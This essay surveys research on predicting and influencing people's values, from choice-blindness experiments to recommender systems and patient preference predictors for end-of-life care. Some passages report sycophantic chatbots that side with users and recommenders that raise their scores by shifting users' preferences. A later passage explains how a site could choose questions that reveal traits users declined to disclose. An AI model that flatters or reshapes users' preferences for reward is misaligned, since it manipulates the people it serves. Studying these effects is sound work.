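Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their moral answers. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. The researchers then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

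By then, a trick with a glued slip of paper had reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the law should forbid email surveillance now seemed to have agreed that the law should permit it.

People corrected a reversal, or said afterwards that something had felt wrong, in slightly under half of cases. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The reversals they missed had moved their apparent position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so these people hadn't started out neutral.

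Hall and colleagues call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. It fits the view that people construct reasons, and perhaps attitudes, as they talk. But someone who sees their own mark next to a statement has good evidence that they agreed with it, which may be why they go along with it. A website's guess is much weaker evidence, so this experiment probably overstates how easily a prediction could reverse a moral view. However, the effects of false feedback may last beyond the conversation. Lund University's *The Choice Blindness Lab* describes experiments in which misleading people about their past choices changed their later preferences.

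Chatbot advice can also influence moral judgments. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had given advice for both sides at different times, and people's judgments tended to follow whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80 percent thought they would have reached the same judgment without the advice.

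Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied more ordinary moral problems in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Chatbots that took the user's side left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated these chatbots' answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbots again.

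A chatbot may not need to know much about someone to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training and instructing a chatbot to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did.

Strong convictions are harder to change. In the study by Hall and colleagues, people were more likely to notice a reversal if they had strongly agreed or disagreed with the original statement. This may be partly because the trick changed their answers more, turning a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. People still missed 31 percent of the reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale.

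People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. How firmly someone holds a view on a particular issue seems more informative. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka found that people whose opposition to torture was more of a moral conviction were less likely to go along with a group that supported it. Some preferences barely move. In *Preference change through choice* (2011), Johansson, Hall and Chater give the example of the choice between "cake or death" that an inquisitor offers heretics in a comedy sketch.

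Judgments about films and bets suggest that moral views vary a great deal in how easily they change. Showing people a prediction is unlikely to persuade many of them that torturing a prisoner for fun is fine, but it could more easily affect what they say about selling kidneys, especially if they have never thought about the issue.

### When changing the person scores best

A system can change people even if nobody designed it to. Suppose its makers score it on how well it satisfies someone, and its actions can affect what satisfies them. It may then score better by changing what the person wants than by giving them what they want now.

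*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the first one a site shows him is worth −100 to him. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100 to him. If the site shows him none, he doesn't change and the total is 0.

If the site shows him a conspiracy video at each of *n* steps, and Bob's preferences at each moment determine the score, the total is:

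−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2)

That comes to 800 points over ten steps, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Changing Bob is the better strategy whenever there are more than two steps. But Bob would score the same ten videos at −1,000 before the change and 1,000 after it.

A recommender that learns to maximize clicks over a long period uses this kind of score, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. It only needs to find that showing a certain video now leads to more clicks later, which requires no concept of persuasion.

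The numbers alone can't show whether the change is bad. Suppose a child hates their first piano lesson but loves all the later ones. The child's scores could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would say the teacher had done the child a favor.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a system when preferences can change. None of them works well in every case.

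| What determines the score | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Can reward changing the person, as with Bob |
| Final preferences | Ignores everything the person objected to earlier |
| Initial preferences | Can lock in early views or make the person miserable later |
| Preferences the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and can still reward unwanted influence |
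| Preferences at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Only the next moment's satisfaction | Can still reward unwanted influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| No version of the person may do worse than without the system | May also leave it able to do almost nothing |

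If a recommender is scored by a user's initial preferences, later changes in those preferences can't raise its score. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and then loses interest, the system would push him back toward conspiracy theories. A model of someone's values that never updates has the same flaw. It could still be steering Dana at 50 toward the answers she gave at 20.

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can even reward it for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

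The last rule in the table allows some influence. A tutor could change what a student enjoys reading if the student would approve of the change both before and after it. But the rule allows no influence in Bob's case, because his original self objects to every conspiracy video. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may also help to represent people's preferences about how their preferences change, which the paper's model can't do directly. Dana might be happy to have her mind changed about hens by a visit to a farm, but not by a month of repetitive advertisements.

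*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a practical way to limit unwanted changes in people's preferences. The researchers train a model on records of what a site showed people and what they chose, then use it to simulate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. They compare these changes with "safe shifts", which they consider unlikely to be harmful. Their two benchmarks are people's initial preferences and the preferences people would develop if the site recommended items at random.

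Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users toward tastes that made them more predictable. When it was also rewarded for choices that users would have valued under the two benchmarks, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the value of users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The recommenders ranked in the same order when the researchers used preferences estimated from users' choices.

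This is encouraging, but the researchers had set up the simulation so that a recommender would do better by changing users' preferences, and real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. It is also unclear what "natural" change would mean for values. Random recommendations are not neutral, because they reflect whatever people have posted. If most posts about hens come from egg producers, a random selection will favor cages.

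### Is there any value to predict?

If people construct their preferences, a system that predicts values may be trying to measure something that doesn't exist. The argument goes like this:

1. A prediction of someone's value can be correct only if they have that value before anyone asks.
2. People often construct their answers when someone asks, and the result depends on the method of asking.
3. Different methods can be equally reasonable and still produce conflicting answers.
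4. Nothing about the person makes one of those answers the true one.
5. So, in these cases, there is no value to predict.

The experiments on bets support the second premise well. The third premise is also plausible for those bets, since people ordinarily show what they want both by choosing and by naming a price.

But Lichtenstein and Slovic designed these closely matched bets to produce reversals. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson (2008) objects that researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions from some unusual tasks. He thinks much of the evidence reflects how hard people find it to judge trade-offs and absolute amounts. Someone may not know whether they will like a "medium" pillow until they lie on one, but they may still have a lasting tendency to sleep badly on hard ones. Similarly, Dana might struggle to say how much more she would pay for cage-free eggs, yet consistently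 object to cruelty.

The first premise is also doubtful. A person can be disposed to give an answer before anyone asks, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it. That disposition may be highly predictable even when the person constructs the answer on the spot. When Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their study in a Las Vegas casino, 87 percent of the people who chose the safe bet in one pair put a higher price on the long shot. Anyone who knew about the earlier study could have predicted that quite well, as long as they specified whether they were predicting a choice or a price.

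A constructed preference can therefore be stable. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, argues that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. A person who works out their view of assisted dying afresh each time may still reach the same view, because they start from the same experiences and principles.

The fourth premise is weaker when people prefer one answer after seeing that their answers conflict. Nine of the 11 men in the interviews changed at least one answer. This is some reason to think their revised answers better reflect what they wanted, although the interviewers pushed them to be consistent. The two who refused to change their answers may have had no single ranking of the bets, only one answer when choosing between them and another when pricing them.

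As with the order of Dana's farm visits, the argument works only for some questions. If her answer changes with the wording and she sees no reason to favor either wording, a model can still predict each answer, but it would be a mistake to call one of them her real value.

### Predictions as offers

A website could also present its prediction as a guess that the person is free to accept or reject. It might ask Dana, "From your other answers, we'd guess you support a ban on hen cages. Is that right?" She may recognize a view she had never put into words, or she may realize the guess is wrong and work out why. This way, the website doesn't have to assume she already had an answer.

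But the offer may influence her reply, just as seeing a displayed rating influences the rating a person gives. A simple experiment could measure this among people for whom the model assigns about equal probability to both answers. The website would suggest to a random half that they might support the ban, and to the rest that they might oppose it.

Suppose 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second say they support the ban. If nobody deliberately contradicts the suggestion, about 50 percent of people would support the ban either way, 20 percent would oppose it either way, and 30 percent would go along with whichever suggestion they got. A website that showed everyone the first suggestion would see 80 percent agree with it, and might conclude that its model predicted their views well.

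The experiment wouldn't identify which people had gone along with the suggestion. Asking people for their own answer first would avoid the problem, but it would remove much of the convenience of predicting. If the website shows its guess first, a "no" from Dana is usually stronger evidence of what she thinks than a "yes", because she has rejected the suggested answer.

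## When it is right to act on a predicted value

A website that guesses Dana's view on hen cages can ask her whether the guess is right, but doctors have to decide how to treat an unconscious patient without being able to ask. These treatment decisions are the best-studied case of acting on predicted values, and the stakes are far higher than in recommending films.

A bad film recommendation does little harm, and the viewer can switch the film off. If doctors wrongly conclude that a patient would refuse a ventilator, the patient dies without being able to object, and probably nobody discovers the mistake. If the doctors wrongly conclude that the patient would want one, they can turn it off later, but the patient may first spend months in a state he or she would have hated.

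Even patients who recover can't confirm whether a prediction of their wishes was right. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that illness may have changed what a patient wants. Researchers therefore test predictions on people who can still answer, using hypothetical scenarios. A system in regular use would get few corrections from real treatment decisions. It could also create a feedback loop if later versions learned from records of treatments that doctors chose on its advice.

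### How well relatives know what a patient wants

Some patients have written an advance directive, which states the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. But most people never write one, and a directive may not cover the situation that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or adult child, whose job in many countries is to choose as the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment.

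Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what they would want in scenarios such as a long coma after a stroke, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists individual studies in which it did.

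These percentages, like other accuracy scores, need to be compared with a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 76.5 percent of the time overall, but a simple rule would have been right more often.

| Choice | Surrogates | Always predicting the most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
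| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The rule has the advantage of being based on the most common choice. But the surrogates also did little better than chance at telling which patients would differ from the majority. Their kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

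One reason may be that people project their own wishes onto others. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. Even when the patient had requested it in an advance directive, people were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. However, the participants were reading short stories, not deciding for someone they loved. Some may also have been considering the patient's quality of life rather than predicting what the patient would choose.

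### Predicting from similar patients or from the patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time. These scenarios were probably easier to predict than the rest, and the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat vague words such as "unlikely". Still, people who knew the patient well did no better than a rule that used no information about the individual.

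In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed improving on this with a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they suggested surveying large numbers of people about their traits, attitudes, experiences and wishes in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. This is much like collaborative filtering for a new user, except that the model relies mainly on traits such as age and religion instead of earlier ratings.

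Predictions based on a patient's group can be wrong for anyone unlike the rest of that group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose training a language model further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and past treatment choices. People could also answer questions about medical scenarios in advance, and relatives could add what they know. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how much they would want their family involved.

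A model that imitates someone's writing may not predict their medical choices. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that these are different tasks, and that imitation should work if the person's writing contains clear clues to their medical wishes. But in that case a relative or doctor could perhaps read those passages directly, and the model would be most useful for finding them among thousands of emails.

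The first test of a machine-learning predictor, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. One version used demographic traits, another used data that medical records would probably contain, and a third added information on personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 percent. As with the stroke scenarios, how much of that accuracy reflects knowledge of individuals depends on how evenly people were divided.

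These systems are far from routine use. In October 2025, Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reported that no hospital had deployed one, though a researcher at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle was taking the first steps toward a pilot. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet finished a detailed prototype of their own design.

### The argument for using a prediction

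The case for using these predictions can be set out like this:

1. Doctors should treat patients who can't decide as those patients would have chosen.
2. When a patient left no clear instructions, a prediction from data is the most accurate evidence of what they would have chosen.
3. Evidence drawn from other people is admissible.
4. So doctors should use the prediction.

Doctors could use the prediction by showing it to the family, following it unless the family objects, or following it even if the family objects. The argument for using it is strongest in the first case and weakest in the last.

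Not everyone accepts the first premise. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Five would not use a predictor because they had decided based on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. Others think families have their own right to decide. The bioethicists Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler find an unlimited right implausible. If a 30-year-old is unconscious after a car crash but could live another 50 years with brief treatment, few people would let the family refuse it because of the family's own preferences.

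A harder problem for the first premise is that patients' preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. A model that perfectly predicts what someone said at 60 could therefore be wrong about what they would want at 80.

The second premise isn't yet established. The Swiss predictor beat partners on one question, but relatives sometimes have information that no model has, such as what the patient said last week. Combining the predictor with relatives' judgment could easily give the best evidence. The premise is more plausible for patients with no relatives or friends, because a predictor then only has to beat a doctor's guess.

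### Buses, wine and evidence about other people

The third premise has attracted the most philosophical criticism. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares predictors with a well-known legal puzzle in which a blue bus hits a woman's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 percent of the blue buses in town, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other company. The statistics still make it likely that the Blue Bus Company was responsible, but most American courts would not hold it liable on statistics alone and would want evidence about this particular bus.

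Sharadin then imagines a patient whose advance directive refuses palliative care. The hospital gives it anyway, because 99.94 percent of people like her want it. Nobody has proposed using predictors this way, but the example is useful because it is hard to say what is wrong with the hospital's decision. The patient still seems to have a serious complaint, but people can be mistaken about their own preferences, so if the statistic is high enough, overriding the directive is more likely than following it to give her what she really wants.

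One explanation is that the hospital violates her autonomy by treating her preference as something her group determines. Sharadin is more tempted by another, that relying on statistics only sounds disrespectful. Suppose a guest brings wine to dinner because the host listens to public radio, and public radio listeners tend to prefer wine to beer. The host may feel insulted to learn this, but the guest was only trying to bring something the host would like, and can still regard the host's taste as the host's own. Sharadin doesn't choose between the explanations, but he concludes that anyone troubled by the bus case should also be troubled by predictors.

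Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that the cases differ. A court presumes that the company isn't liable, and the evidence has to overcome that presumption. When neither treatment is clearly better for a patient, there is often no presumption to overcome. A predictor would also use any available evidence about the individual patient, and relatives could still correct it unless doctors had to follow it. This is a good reply for many decisions, but not for all. Doctors normally try to restart a patient's heart unless they have clear reason to think the patient would object, so a prediction that the patient would refuse does have to overcome a presumption.

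A related objection is that respecting someone's autonomy means acting on that person's own reasons. Suppose an elderly, devout Catholic would consider her religion when choosing a treatment, but never her age. A predictor that used both would rely on something she rejects as a reason. The three bioethicists answer that the predictor treats her age as evidence of what she would choose, not as a reason for choosing it. In one of their examples, a patient was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it, but including it raises the chance of a correct prediction from 55 to 75 percent.

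They also imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses all your medical preferences. Most people would want the spouse to use any evidence that works. But the prize depends only on the answers, so the example assumes that the method doesn't matter, and for some patients it does. Earp and colleagues cite figures in which about 22 percent still give priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. The bioethicists accept that such wishes deserve weight, and a patient who objects to a predictor in advance could opt out.

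A personalized predictor partly avoids the objection. It might cite an old email in which the patient, upset after a friend's father had a stroke, wrote that he would never want to live like that. The email would be evidence of his reasons as well as his choice. But a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction, so relatives should read the email themselves.

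### A man with no family and no record

*Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin, 2019) discusses the case of Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man with cancer that has spread to his brain. He can't speak or swallow, and he has no family or friends. He will probably die within weeks without a feeding tube and a surgical opening in his windpipe, and he is likely to die within six months even with them. A doctor has read that Black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and wonders whether Mr T would want the procedures.

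Using his race this way risks stereotyping him, and it may also let past mistreatment affect his care. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. Someone who asks for every treatment because they fear doctors will give up on them might choose differently with a doctor they trusted. A model trained on such choices would predict the request without detecting that fear was the reason for it.

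Leaving race out may not solve this, because other traits can act as proxies for it, and the model might then predict less accurately for the patients it was meant to protect. Sharadin also asks which other traits a predictor should use. Religion seems acceptable to him, but a preference for football over basketball doesn't, even if it predicts treatment choices well, because it isn't central to most people's identity. He doubts there is a principled way to decide how much each trait should count.

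That last worry seems partly answerable, because a regression estimates the weights from data and researchers can test them on people who weren't in that data. But two models can be equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for Mr T. Sharadin suggests giving equal weight to all reasonable models and treating their predictions as independent evidence. If researchers fitted the models to the same survey, though, the predictions aren't independent, and treating them as independent would make doctors too confident.

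Now suppose that a well-tested model finds that 90 percent of people like Mr T would refuse the procedures. Whether that is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly withholding treatment is *c* times as bad as wrongly giving it, doctors should withhold it only when the chance that he would refuse is above:

*c*/(*c* + 1)

If *c* is 20, the threshold is about 95 percent, so doctors should treat him. If *c* is 5, perhaps because he has only months to live either way, the threshold is 83 percent and they should withhold treatment. If the model instead predicted that 90 percent would want the procedures, doctors should provide them in both cases. The same confidence can therefore justify giving a treatment but not withholding it.

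For many patients, doctors could start treatment while they look for a relative or a document, but with Mr T there may be nothing more to find. If the doctors refused to use the prediction, the decision would still be made for him, based on their own views or the hospital's habits, which may fit him even less well. Using the prediction seems reasonable if the doctors have first looked for any record of his wishes, and if the 90 percent figure is accurate for people like him. The second condition is hard to meet because few people in any survey will share his age, race, illness and circumstances, so much of the estimate will come from people who differ from him in some important way.

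### A value that Dana disowns

Suppose instead that Dana is healthy, and her clinic's software predicts that she would refuse long-term dialysis because she cares most about not being a burden. She reads this and says it isn't true of her.

She might mean that the software is wrong, and then her denial is evidence against the prediction. Or she might recognize the fear of being a burden but think it is a bad reason to die, and not want anyone to act on it. The software could then have correctly predicted what she would say in a low moment but misjudged her considered view. The clinic should not act on the prediction in either case. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* similarly argues that inferred preferences must not replace a patient's own account when the patient can give one.

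Suppose the software is extremely accurate and Dana is deceiving herself. Her doctor could reasonably ask whether she has ever worried about being a burden. But her answer is a decision as well as evidence about her preferences, and she has the authority to make it even if she is mistaken, just as she may refuse an operation that would help her. This also seems to be the best explanation of why it is wrong to override an advance directive at 99.94 percent. The patient has already decided, whereas Mr T has made no decision that a prediction could override.

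The clinic should record Dana's correction where doctors will see it if she later loses the ability to speak. Otherwise, the software could make the same prediction again when she can no longer object. Asking more people about their wishes in advance would be better still. In a pilot that Northeastern University describes, an AI voice assistant did this with 55 older emergency patients, and 49 completed the conversation.

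### Questions that reveal more than they ask

A personalized predictor needs intimate data. Earp and colleagues reply that patients can consent to share their data, and that hospitals could run the model on their own computers so that the data stays in the hospital, which addresses much of the worry about leaks. But Dana's emails also contain her friends' secrets, and her friends haven't consented. Consent is even harder to get if nobody asked the patient before they lost capacity. Relatives might agree on the patient's behalf, but the patient may have been hiding some of the messages from them.

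People can also reveal traits without sharing anything that seems private. *Recommending with an Agenda*, by Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, showed how a film site could infer a trait that a user had declined to disclose, such as gender or political affiliation. The site would ask new users to rate a few films, supposedly to improve their recommendations, but would choose the films whose ratings best reveal the trait.

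The method adds one term to matrix factorization, an offset for how people with the trait tend to rate each film. Suppose people with the trait give certain films 4 stars on average and everyone else gives them 3, with random variation of about 1 star around each average. If the two groups are equally common, one rating of 4 raises the chance that the user has the trait from 50 to 62 percent, and five such ratings raise it to 92 percent. The real method also allows for each user's own tastes, which makes ratings of similar films less informative than in this example. After each rating, the method chooses the next film to be rated, picking the one that should most reduce the risk of a wrong guess.

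Bhagat and colleagues tested this method on three datasets, including MovieLens. With ten questions, it was 3 to 20 percent more accurate than the methods they compared it with. The site's recommendations didn't get worse, so a user would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

A questionnaire about values could do the same, and probably more easily, since its answers are more closely tied to politics and religion than most film ratings. Dana might refuse to state her religion and then reveal it by answering questions about assisted dying, Sunday shopping and inheritance. The methods that choose informative questions to save people's time could, with little change, choose questions that reveal what people have withheld. Letting people skip sensitive questions isn't enough to protect them. A site would also have to limit what it infers from the questions they do answer, and outsiders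 would need some way to check that it does.

### What people think of moral scores

A system could also score someone's behavior for traits such as loyalty or generosity and show the score to others. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon asked 446 people in the UK about using AI to measure various traits. For moral traits, 40 percent called it unacceptable and 26 percent acceptable. People objected more to measuring mental health (49 percent unacceptable, 23 percent acceptable) and less to measuring other personality traits (34 percent unacceptable, 30 percent acceptable). They were more accepting when they expected the measurements to be good.

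Purcell and Bonnefon think people expect AI to measure their morals poorly partly because they overestimate how unusual they are. The researchers sorted 495 Americans into 16 moral profiles, according to whether each person scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They showed them a chart of how common the profiles were and asked them to guess which bar was theirs. Eighty-eight percent picked a bar shorter than their own. Paying a second group for correct guesses didn't remove the bias. In another study, people tended to think AI would do worse with unusual profiles, and the more strongly they thought so, the worse they expected it to do with their own.

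People may still be right to feel special. As with Schwartz's values, people with the same broad priorities can disagree about particular questions, so someone with a common profile may have an unusual set of views. And if predictions do make people look more average than they are, people have some reason to expect a machine to miss what is distinctive about them.

People are much more willing to have doctors use predictions on their behalf than to have their morals scored. In a survey that Sharadin cites, 78.9 percent of patients wanted data from other people to play some part in decisions about their care if they couldn't decide for themselves. People may see the two differently because a treatment prediction is meant to get patients what they want, while a moral score could help an employer or landlord turn them away. Purcell and Bonnefon didn't specify who would see the scores, so their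 survey can't show whether people object to being scored or to what others might do with the scores.
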